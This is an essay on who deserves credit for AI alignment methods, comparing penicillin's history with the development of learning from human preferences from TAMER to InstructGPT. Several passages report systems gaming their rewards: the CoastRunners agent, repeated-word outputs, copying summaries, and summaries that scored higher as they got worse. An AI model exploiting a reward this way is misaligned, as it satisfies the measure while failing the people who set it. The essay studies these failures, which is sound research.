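# Who gets credit for an alignment method: those who proposed it or those who made it work

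## Origination, implementation and counts by discipline

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, a definition close to the one in *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023). Much of the field's output is methods for training AI systems or checking their work. Usually one group first describes a method and another later makes it work in a trained system, though occasionally the same people do both. Both groups can call the method theirs, and no settled rule divides the credit between them.

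Credit for alignment methods matters beyond personal fairness because people also count the methods by academic discipline. They use the count to judge whether alignment needs people from philosophy, economics, psychology, law and other outside fields, or mainly needs expertise in machine learning. The count may change depending on whether they credit the people who proposed each method or the people who built it.

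The field's history makes such a difference likely. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the study of extreme risks from AI into three periods. Until about 2000, writers such as the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good speculated about very intelligent machines without a formal theory or experiments. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute devoted to safe advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned about imagined AI systems with tools from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Experiments on real systems became common only after 2014, when large neural networks made them possible. Ideas from the first two periods therefore had to be implemented later, by people who may well have had different training from those who proposed them.

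### Some machine-learning terms

In machine learning, a model is the program produced by training on data. Burden et al. describe a language model as predicting the next word in a sequence based on the text it was trained on. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pre-training), then give it a much shorter round of training for a particular task or style of behaviour (fine-tuning). They can fine-tune copies of one pre-trained model for different purposes. This complicates the question of credit a little, since anyone who builds an alignment method as a form of fine-tuning starts from a model that took other people far more work.

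Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system, called an agent, acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. The designer has to decide what earns the reward, and a simple formula seldom captures everything they wanted. Ji and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the items that raised its score and neglected speed. They call this reward hacking. Many alignment methods are attempts to get a better reward than a designer could write down.

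A judge is the person or model that evaluates the system's output. A baseline is the result a new method has to beat, such as the same model's performance without the new training step. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. For example, a person needs this kind of help to approve a computer program that is too long for them to find its errors in the time available.

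### Four stages from idea to use

Origination is the first statement of an idea definite enough that someone else could try to build it. A general hope that machines might learn human values is too vague to qualify. Implementation is the work of making the idea function in a trained system, including changes the proposer did not foresee. Those changes matter when dividing credit, because a builder who finds that the idea fails as written and works out what is missing has made an intellectual contribution as well as a practical one.

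Between the idea and its everyday use a method passes through four stages:

1. Proposal: someone states the idea definitely enough for others to attempt it.
2. First demonstration: a small or simplified experiment shows that the idea can work at all.
3. Working method: a version of the idea trains a capable model on a realistic task and beats a stated baseline.
4. Deployment: people outside the research team use a system that developers trained with the method.

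The proposal counts as origination, and most of the implementation happens in the last two stages. The first demonstration is harder to classify because the proposers may run it themselves to support their idea, and it may leave most of the difficulties of a full-sized system unaddressed.

### Penicillin

Penicillin, the first widely used antibiotic, went through similar stages of development, and the people involved argued openly about who deserved credit.

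In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his cultures and that the bacteria around it had died. Liljestrand (1945), in *Award ceremony speech*, which introduced that year's Nobel laureates in medicine, recounts that filtered broth in which Fleming had grown the mould stopped staphylococci from growing even when diluted 500 to 800 times, and did not harm white blood cells. This made a medicine conceivable, but Fleming's paper of June 1929 mentioned treatment only in passing, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. The more obvious use at the time was in the laboratory, for separating bacteria that penicillin killed from those it did not. Fleming's assistants obtained only crude solutions of the unstable substance, and the biochemist Harold Raistrick also failed to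 purify it.

Fleming's paper passes the test for origination, since other people could and did try to build on it. But the origin can also be placed earlier. Liljestrand began with Louis Pasteur, who in 1877, working with Joubert, saw airborne bacteria destroy cultures of anthrax and recognised that this might lead to treatments. Emmerich and Loew tried to develop one in 1899, with disappointing results. Liljestrand said the laureates of 1945 had realised "Pasteur's idea", which would put Fleming among the implementers. Fleming still seems the better candidate for having proposed penicillin in particular, because he identified a mould that others could grow, while Pasteur had only a principle, though the 1899 attempt shows it was definite enough for somebody to try.

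The first demonstration is also open to dispute. Fleming tried penicillin on infected wounds, with moderate success in some cases. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, reports that Cecil George Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used it in 1930 to cure newborn babies of an eye infection. Little followed from either effort. In 1938 the pathologist Howard Florey and the biochemist Ernst Chain, both at Oxford, chose penicillin as one of the antibacterial substances they would study. Extracting it was still the obstacle until their colleague Norman Heatley found a way. According to Brack (2015), in *Norman Heatley*, he mixed the cooled mould juice with ether, which took up the penicillin and left some of the impurities behind. He then mixed the ether with slightly alkaline water, which drew the penicillin back out, and freeze-dried the result into a brown powder that was about 1% penicillin.

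On 25 May 1940 the Oxford team infected eight mice with streptococcus and treated four of them. By 3:45 the next morning the four untreated mice were dead, while the treated ones survived the night. If a first demonstration only has to show that an idea can work, Paine gave one ten years before Oxford. The mouse experiment was much better evidence because it had untreated animals for comparison. After it, Florey put his department's resources behind the project.

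The Oxford team then had to show that the drug worked in people. The first patient they tried to cure, a policeman with a severe infection, improved within days in February 1941 but died after the supply ran out. The University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* describes later trials on 15 seriously ill patients and 172 with localised infections, which the physician Ethel Florey closely supervised. Liljestrand insisted on comparing patients who received penicillin with others who had the same care without it, a group that a machine-learning researcher would call a baseline.

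Deploying penicillin required further invention, most of it in the United States. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, increased the yield tenfold. The laboratory also found a more productive mould on a cantaloupe from a local market. Drug companies had to design new cooling and mixing equipment to grow the mould in deep, aerated tanks instead of on the surface of shallow vessels. The American Chemical Society puts American output at 21 billion units in 1943 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, a more than 300-fold increase.

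| Stage | Penicillin | Fields of the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Fleming's observation (1928) and paper (1929) | Bacteriology |
| First demonstration | Paine's patients (1930) or the Oxford mouse test (1940) | Pathology; for the mouse test, biochemistry as well |
| Working method | Oxford purification and trials on patients (1940–43) | Biochemistry, pathology, clinical medicine |
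| Deployment | Mass production, chiefly American (1941–45) | Microbiology, mycology, chemistry, chemical engineering |

The Nobel committee chose Fleming, Chain and Florey from this list and honoured them jointly "for the discovery of penicillin and its curative effect in various infectious diseases". The Nobel Prize page records a one-third share for each. The nominators had divided the work more sharply. One 1945 nomination named only Fleming, for the discovery, and Florey, for the curative effect. Liljestrand's own nomination made the same division but put Chain beside Florey. Another listed Alfred Newton Richards, an American professor of pharmacology, with Fleming and Florey. Richards had chaired the wartime committee that brought the American drug companies into the project, so this nominator was apparently willing to honour someone for his part in deployment.

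The newspapers preferred Fleming. Florey complained to a friend that, although they were right to call Fleming the discoverer of penicillin, they wrongly implied that he had done the work that revealed its medical use. Even after the joint award, a New Zealand newspaper, the Dominion, reported in *NOBEL PRIZE AWARDS* (1945) that the awarding institute recognised Fleming as the real discoverer and praised the other two for "exploiting the discovery". Heatley received no share of the prize, and his first major honour, an honorary doctorate from Oxford, came in 1990. The Oxford professor Henry Harris, whom Brack quotes, described the history as a chain in which each man depended on the one before, ending with "without Heatley, no penicillin". This seems fair as a statement about causes, but it does not settle how much credit each man should get, since by the same reasoning there would have been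 no penicillin without Fleming either.

### Counting by discipline

A disciplinary tally counts how many methods, or what share of the credit for them, belongs to each academic field. Even a tally of penicillin alone depends on how credit is assigned. If all the credit goes to the proposal, bacteriology gets all of it. If credit follows the three Nobel shares, bacteriology, pathology and biochemistry get a third each. The nomination that left out Chain would give half to bacteriology, half to pathology and nothing to any kind of chemistry, although the drug did not exist in usable form until biochemists had extracted it. If credit goes to deployment, chemical engineering enters the tally. Patent law and journals' authorship rules would divide the credit in still other ways, and the formula for sharing one unit of credit among several contributors is a separate choice.

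Counts by discipline also depend on how broadly each field is defined. Bacteriology is a branch of microbiology, so the same field appears at the beginning and end of penicillin's development unless the two are counted separately.

The word "discipline" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the field a person trained in or the field an idea came from. Even under the first meaning, sources classify Heatley differently. He had a doctorate in biochemistry, and Brack and the American Chemical Society treat him as a biochemist. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, calls him a fungal expert, and the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford calls him a microbiologist, though each label describes something he did. Florey presents another problem, because he was a pathologist who thought that pathology needed more chemistry and hired chemists to supply it. A tally that credits the head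 of the laboratory will record the chemists' work as pathology.

An idea can come from a different field than the person who uses it. The University of Oxford case study describes Moyer as a microbiologist, but his corn-steep liquor came from a laboratory that was looking for uses for agricultural waste and tried the liquor in nearly all its fermentation work. Pfizer, which opened the first large deep-tank penicillin plant in 1944, had developed its fermentation technique about twenty years earlier to make citric acid. A count by training would classify these contributions differently from a count by the source of the idea.

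The same can happen with an alignment method. Suppose a computer scientist reads about auctions in an economics journal and turns the idea into a way of training language models. The method belongs to computer science if classified by her background, but to economics if classified by the source of the idea. A count by researchers' backgrounds is evidence about who produced the methods, and so about whom the field might hire. Counting by the source of ideas gives evidence about which bodies of knowledge proved useful, but doesn't settle whether alignment needs to hire economists or computer scientists who read economics.

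## Learning from human preferences: from the first proposals to the 2017 experiments

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgments about which of two behaviours is better, so nobody has to write a reward by hand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human judgments, which can be comparisons or scores, and then trains a system to produce outputs that the model rates highly. The reward model is a learned function that predicts how highly a judge would rate an output.

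In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots and agents that played video games. Computer scientists in Texas, Paris and Oregon had published most of the method's ingredients by 2012, but had tested them on much smaller problems, often with a program in place of the human judge. The 2017 team therefore has a strong claim to credit for making the method work, but it is harder to decide who deserves credit for proposing it.

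### Scores from human trainers

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, described an agent that people train by signalling approval or disapproval while they watch it act. The agent turns each signal into a number and fits a function that predicts this number from how an action changes the situation. It then takes the action with the highest prediction. Once the predictions are good enough, the agent can carry on without the trainer.

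This function is already a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of the situation. The agent looks only one action ahead instead of adding up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered its later consequences.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested their method with human trainers on Tetris, where a player clears lines by filling them with falling blocks. By its third game, the agent cleared about 66 lines. They compared it with four methods that learned without a trainer, and three of those were still clearing none. However, the best of the four cleared more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games, so human feedback made learning faster but did not make the final player better. The paper also reported that lay users could train such agents in two domains.

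Other researchers had let people reward agents before TAMER. For example, Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent that learned from people in an online social world. According to Knox and Stone, Cobot used human reward as the reward signal in a standard learning algorithm, while TAMER built a model of that reward. They also pointed to earlier research suggesting that human scoring changes as the learner improves, because trainers raise their standards.

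### Comparisons in place of scores

A person who cannot score behaviour consistently may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, built a training method on such comparisons. They had swarm robotics in mind, where many small robots must produce a collective behaviour. An expert would struggle to demonstrate what one robot should do, or to write a reward for it, but can recognise when the swarm is doing better.

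In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program fits a scoring function to the rankings and searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from the earlier ones. The robot then demonstrates the new policy, and the cycle repeats. The program groups similar sensor and motor readings into states and measures the fraction of time the robot spends in each. A policy's score is a weighted sum of these fractions, with the weights chosen to fit the expert's rankings.

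In one simulated experiment, a robot had to cross a maze. It reached the goal after demonstrating 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the program used the rankings directly without fitting a function to them. Akrour and colleagues computed the preferences with a rule instead of asking a human expert. The rule favoured whichever policy came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

The next year, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) changed how the program picked what to show the expert. The program now estimated how useful the expert's answer would be, so that it could learn from fewer rankings. It again learned a linear function (a weighted sum) that scored trajectories (complete records of an agent's attempt at a task). They tested it on two standard problems. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the other, the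 agent sets drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over twelve months.

On both problems, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that works out a reward from an expert's demonstration. That is impressively few, given that each ranking shows only whether the new attempt beats the previous best. But Akrour and colleagues again "emulated" the expert, for reproducibility. In the cancer problem, for instance, a rule chose the treatment that left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity.

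Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked an expert to compare short clips, since these are easier to judge than whole attempts (*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*). Both clips in a pair start from the same situation. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do. It uses the answers to infer the policy, without learning a reward.

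Their four environments were mountain car, a two-link robot that has to swing itself into a handstand, a cart that balances a pole, and a bicycle that has to stay upright. The program learned the target policy in all four. In mountain car, 50 carefully chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Here too the judge was a program, an "automated expert" written by Wilson and colleagues that had access to the target policy and answered with some random error.

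A German group was working on the same problem. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) summarises a 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues, who wanted to free reinforcement learning from numerical rewards. In medicine, for example, a designer has to assign a number to a patient's death, and it is hard to tell how this fairly arbitrary choice affects the treatment the agent learns. They instead ranked the actions available in each situation. Members of the group had published an earlier version in 2011, in the same conference volume as Akrour's first paper, but Wilson and colleagues point out that it relied on a known reward function and did not involve an expert.

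It is therefore difficult to name one originator. Akrour and colleagues in Paris credited Brochu and colleagues with first investigating this kind of interactive loop in 2007, in a program that helped users find a good-looking computer image by comparing pairs of images. The program fit a function to a person's comparisons and used it to choose what to show next, though it did not use reinforcement learning.

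Some robots did learn from people's comparisons before 2017. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag developed a controller that learns from a human expert's preferences and tested it in simulation and on a small physical robot. In their 2014 experiments, Akrour and colleagues mostly used a simulated user that made mistakes. They also trained Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot, to reach poses such as a raised hand, but did not say who supplied the feedback.

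### The 2017 algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied human comparisons of behaviour to deep reinforcement learning, in which many-layered neural networks choose the actions. These agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could watch. People therefore judged a small sample of the behaviour, and a reward model trained on their judgements supplied the reward for the rest.

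The system has two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward model. Three processes update them:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that they can't compare the two.
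3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. The first sends clips to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first.

Fitting the reward model requires a formula that connects rewards to choices. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

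P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons and is closely related to a choice rule by the psychologists Luce and Shepard.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual answer, so it is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training changes the reward model to reduce the total penalty, so answers that were given a low probability change the model more. The prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' totals, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

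Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this basic recipe. One was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The formula alone implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare when one clip is much better, but people sometimes press the wrong key however easy the choice is. Half of the random answers will favour A, so the adjusted probability is 0.9 times the original plus 0.05:

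| R(A) minus R(B) | Probability of choosing A, formula alone | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% |

The adjustment matters most in the last row. If someone picks B there by accident, the adjustment lowers the penalty from about 5.0 to 2.9, so the mistake distorts the reward model less. The Paris team had also been concerned about errors, but in 2014 Akrour and colleagues assumed that users make them only when two behaviours are close in value.

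Another change was to train an ensemble of reward models, three in most experiments. Each model learned from a different random resample of the comparisons, and the program averaged their normalised predictions. To choose its questions, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and wrote that ideally the program would estimate the value of each answer, citing APRIL, an older method that was more sophisticated in this respect.

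### What the experiments found

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. Each task came with a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. After a person had compared 700 pairs of clips, the agent did nearly as well on all eight tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

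People did better than the program on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. They were asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with people making 5,500 comparisons per game. On the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one that learned from the true reward, because the judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert it did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Breakout and Space Invaders it improved a lot but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the program made the comparisons instead of people.

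In all these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run, though Christiano and colleagues give about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's listing. The human work took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game took about $36 of labour at the American minimum wage and $25 of computing, so human judgment no longer cost far more than the computing.

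The team also taught agents behaviours for which no reward function existed. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. These results are perhaps the best evidence that the method is useful, because comparisons are only needed where nobody can write down the reward.

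The evidence from real people is more limited than these results suggest. Each human-feedback curve on the benchmark tasks comes from a single run, while the curves for the other methods average three or five runs. Most of the judges on those tasks were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but one author gave the feedback on two robotics tasks, and the authors also gave the feedback for the new behaviours.

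Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. The early comparisons covered only the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so the reward model was unreliable on later play. Akrour's method had alternated between judging and training from the beginning, so this result partly confirms the earlier design.

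On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, while on Atari neither was consistently better. This is some reason to trace the 2017 method to Akrour and Wilson rather than to TAMER, even though TAMER used a reward model and human judges first.

### How the 2017 team divided the credit

Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented the technique. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They said their "key contribution" was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to much more complex behaviours.

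This seems a fair account, and a more explicit one than most papers give. Scaling up also required changes to the method. Akrour's linear functions could not have scored raw images from a video game, so the team replaced them with neural networks and then had to handle a reward that kept changing while the policy trained on it. They also showed people short clips rather than whole trajectories. By their estimate, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, using less than ten times as much human time. Under the definition of implementation that includes changes the proposer did not foresee, all of this work earns credit.

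Christiano and colleagues described Akrour's rewards as depending on "hand-coded features", which is true of the 2014 pole-balancing experiment, where nine features were laid out in advance, but not of the 2012 method. In that method, the program formed its own features by grouping sensor and motor readings, and Akrour and colleagues had stressed that this required no knowledge of the domain. The earlier and later work did differ in scale, but the 2012 method was more general than a reader of the 2017 paper would think.

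The 2017 work probably falls between a first demonstration and a working method. TAMER and the Paris and Oregon experiments had already shown that agents could learn from this kind of feedback. The 2017 agents were capable by the standards of the time, but games and simulated robots are only loosely realistic tasks, and the stated aim was to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, not to beat it. Researchers more clearly achieved a working method when they applied RLHF to language models.

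### The proposal as a route to alignment

Christiano has a much better claim to proposing learning from human preferences as a way to make advanced AI safe than to inventing the technique. In online posts from about 2014 to 2015, he argued for building AI systems around human evaluations of what they do.

In one of these posts, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, Christiano observes that most thinking about AI safety had concerned machines that pursue goals and how to make those goals agreeable to people. He proposes an alternative, with an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

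Christiano's proposal is specific enough to build, but the procedure was not new. It has almost the same structure as TAMER, which also predicted a person's rating of each action and chose the action with the highest predicted rating. TAMER relied on a similar assumption, that the person had thought about the long-term consequences. Christiano added the idealised judge, who considers every action at length, and an argument that powerful AI systems should work this way.

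The 2017 algorithm also departs from his proposal by training the agent to maximize predicted reward over many steps, which is closer to pursuing a goal than to choosing each action by its rating. Its design therefore comes mostly from preference-based reinforcement learning, and its purpose from the discussion of AI safety. Christiano and colleagues did not cite the posts. When they described the danger of systems whose objectives differ from human values, they cited Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a paper on safety problems that Christiano and Amodei co-wrote.

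The claim about purpose also has limits, because the practical problem of getting a machine to do what someone wants, when they can't write it down, had motivated the technique for years before 2017. Knox and Stone noted in 2008 that for agents that serve people, the correct behaviour sometimes depends on what a particular person prefers. The Paris team wanted to train robots whose desired behaviour nobody could specify, which is close to the difficulty that the 2017 team began with. Neither group presented its method as protection against advanced AI, so Christiano still seems the right person to credit with that proposal.

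### Whether the credit leaves machine learning

In a tally by researchers' training, it makes no difference whether credit goes to those who proposed the method or those who made it work. Knox and Stone worked in a computer science department, and Wilson's team in a school of electrical engineering and computer science. In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) gives preference-based reinforcement learning as the topic of his PhD at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Christiano, says that Christiano completed a PhD in learning theory in 2017. Most tallies would count learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, as machine learning. A tally with finer categories might separate it from robotics, but philosophy, economics and psychology would get no credit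 either way.

An originator has to propose a method that somebody else could try to build. The 2017 team cited Bostrom, a philosopher, for posing the problem but not for such a method, so philosophy could share the credit only if posing the problem were enough.

Credit is divided differently if it goes to the sources of the ideas. Knox and Stone compared their method to clicker training, in which an animal learns from a sound it associates with a reward, and took the idea of a trainer's rising standards from research on animal learning. Akrour and colleagues based their grouping of sensor readings on an article about vision and consciousness in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The 2017 algorithm used none of these ideas, but it used the formula from statistics and psychology to turn comparisons into rewards. Statistics and psychology would therefore get some credit for the 2017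 method, whether the rest went to Akrour or to Christiano.

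## Preference training in language models, from 2017 to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments showed that RLHF worked in video games and with simulated robots. Over the next five years, researchers at OpenAI applied it to language models, and in November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The work changed leaders several times, and each team faced problems that had not come up in the 2017 work. Credit for implementing RLHF therefore also has to be divided.

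### Who did what at OpenAI

Christiano's 2023 account of the history is one participant's recollection, but it covers work that never appeared in a paper. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped him build a first version with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text. It did not look promising enough to scale up. Transformers, the design behind later language models, were not yet available. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, a timetable he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic.

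Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and go on to debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. By Christiano's account, Irving was more convinced than he was that they should work on language models. In 2018 Irving started a larger team. It had to build the software for training language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, the model it would use. The team finished its first project in 2019.

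Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. The team published a second paper in 2020, which Christiano describes as polishing the result until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, replaced him.

| Work | Led by | Authors on the paper |
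|---|---|---|
| LSTM prototype (2017) | Christiano, with Radford | No paper |
| Style and summaries (2019) | Irving | 8 |
| Summaries (2020) | Christiano | 9 |
| Following instructions (2022) | Lowe and Leike | 20 |

Only Christiano and Jeff Wu are authors of all three papers. Irving is an author of the first and is thanked in the second for guidance on earlier stages of the project. He is neither an author of the third nor thanked in it, though it cites earlier papers he co-wrote. Dividing the credit by the 2022 author list would leave out Irving, who started the language-model team.

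### The training pipeline

By 2022 the method had three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Reward model: people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning: the fine-tuned model writes answers and trains on the reward model's scores for them.

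The second and third steps come from the 2017 algorithm. The first was new, because the 2017 agents had started out untrained. The third step also gained a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training increases is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the 2020 paper it was 0.05, which gives the following results for three imaginary summaries of one post:

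| Summary | Score r | How much likelier than under the starting model | Penalty | Total R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | No change | 0 | 1.50 |
| B | 2.0 | 100 times | 0.23 | 1.77 |
| C | 2.5 | 1 billion times | 1.04 | 1.46 |

C has the highest score but the lowest total, so training would push the model towards B. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, so making a 48-token summary a billion times more probable takes only about a 1.5-fold increase in the probability of each token.

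The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues removed it in a test for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the model wrote strings of repeated words, such as "easily easily easily", that still scored well. The researchers had taken the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used it in systems that composed music and held conversations.

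### 2019: labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In their easier tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, so they compared more options for each passage they read. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. They also preferred its cheerful continuations 77% of the time over those of a model trained on a program's ratings of positive sentiment, so human judgment added something the program's ratings lacked.

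Summarising was harder. After 60,000 labels, the model had mostly learned to copy, and whole sentences from the source appeared in its summaries 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Judges still preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying because of the copying. The judges liked the model's summaries slightly less than those from a trivial program that copied the first three sentences.

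Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But the researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. Some labellers may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

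Judging summaries is harder than judging whether a robot is hopping, as contractors did in 2017, because it requires weighing accuracy, coverage and style against one another. When choosing the best of four summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. Chance alone would give 25%.

The 2017 team had found that people need to keep judging new behaviour as training goes on. Ziegler and colleagues collected these judgments continuously, using labellers from the company Scale AI. On Reddit posts, judges preferred the resulting model's output to that of a model trained on labels collected in advance 64% of the time. However, continuous collection made quality control very difficult, because by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

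One night, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers found out when they woke up. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run that goes wrong.

### 2020: a working method

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix these problems. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the labels. They trained labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and dismissed those who performed worst. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed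 with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73%.

The team used models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and gathered about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but judges still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. That model also summarised news articles well without training on news.

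In the experiments, as the model was trained further to raise the reward model's score, its summaries improved at first and then got worse while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries that people liked least. Stiennon and colleagues noted that optimising ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of summary quality, leads to the same problem, with quality peaking sooner and at a lower level.

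"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) is the first of the OpenAI papers that clearly presents a working method. Böhm and colleagues had come close in 2019, when they trained a summariser on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and people preferred its output to that of a system trained on ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 paper, traced their reward model to earlier research on ranking search results.

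### 2022: from one task to any instruction

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the pipeline to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Summarising had been a single task, but customers of a general language model make all kinds of requests. The team first needed examples of these requests, but few people were sending instructions to GPT-3 because it continued whatever text it received. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts. Most later prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT.

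The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs, the reward model learned them too closely and judged new answers less accurately, so the team kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

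In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3. When GPT-3 received a few worked examples to imitate, the figure was 71%. Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

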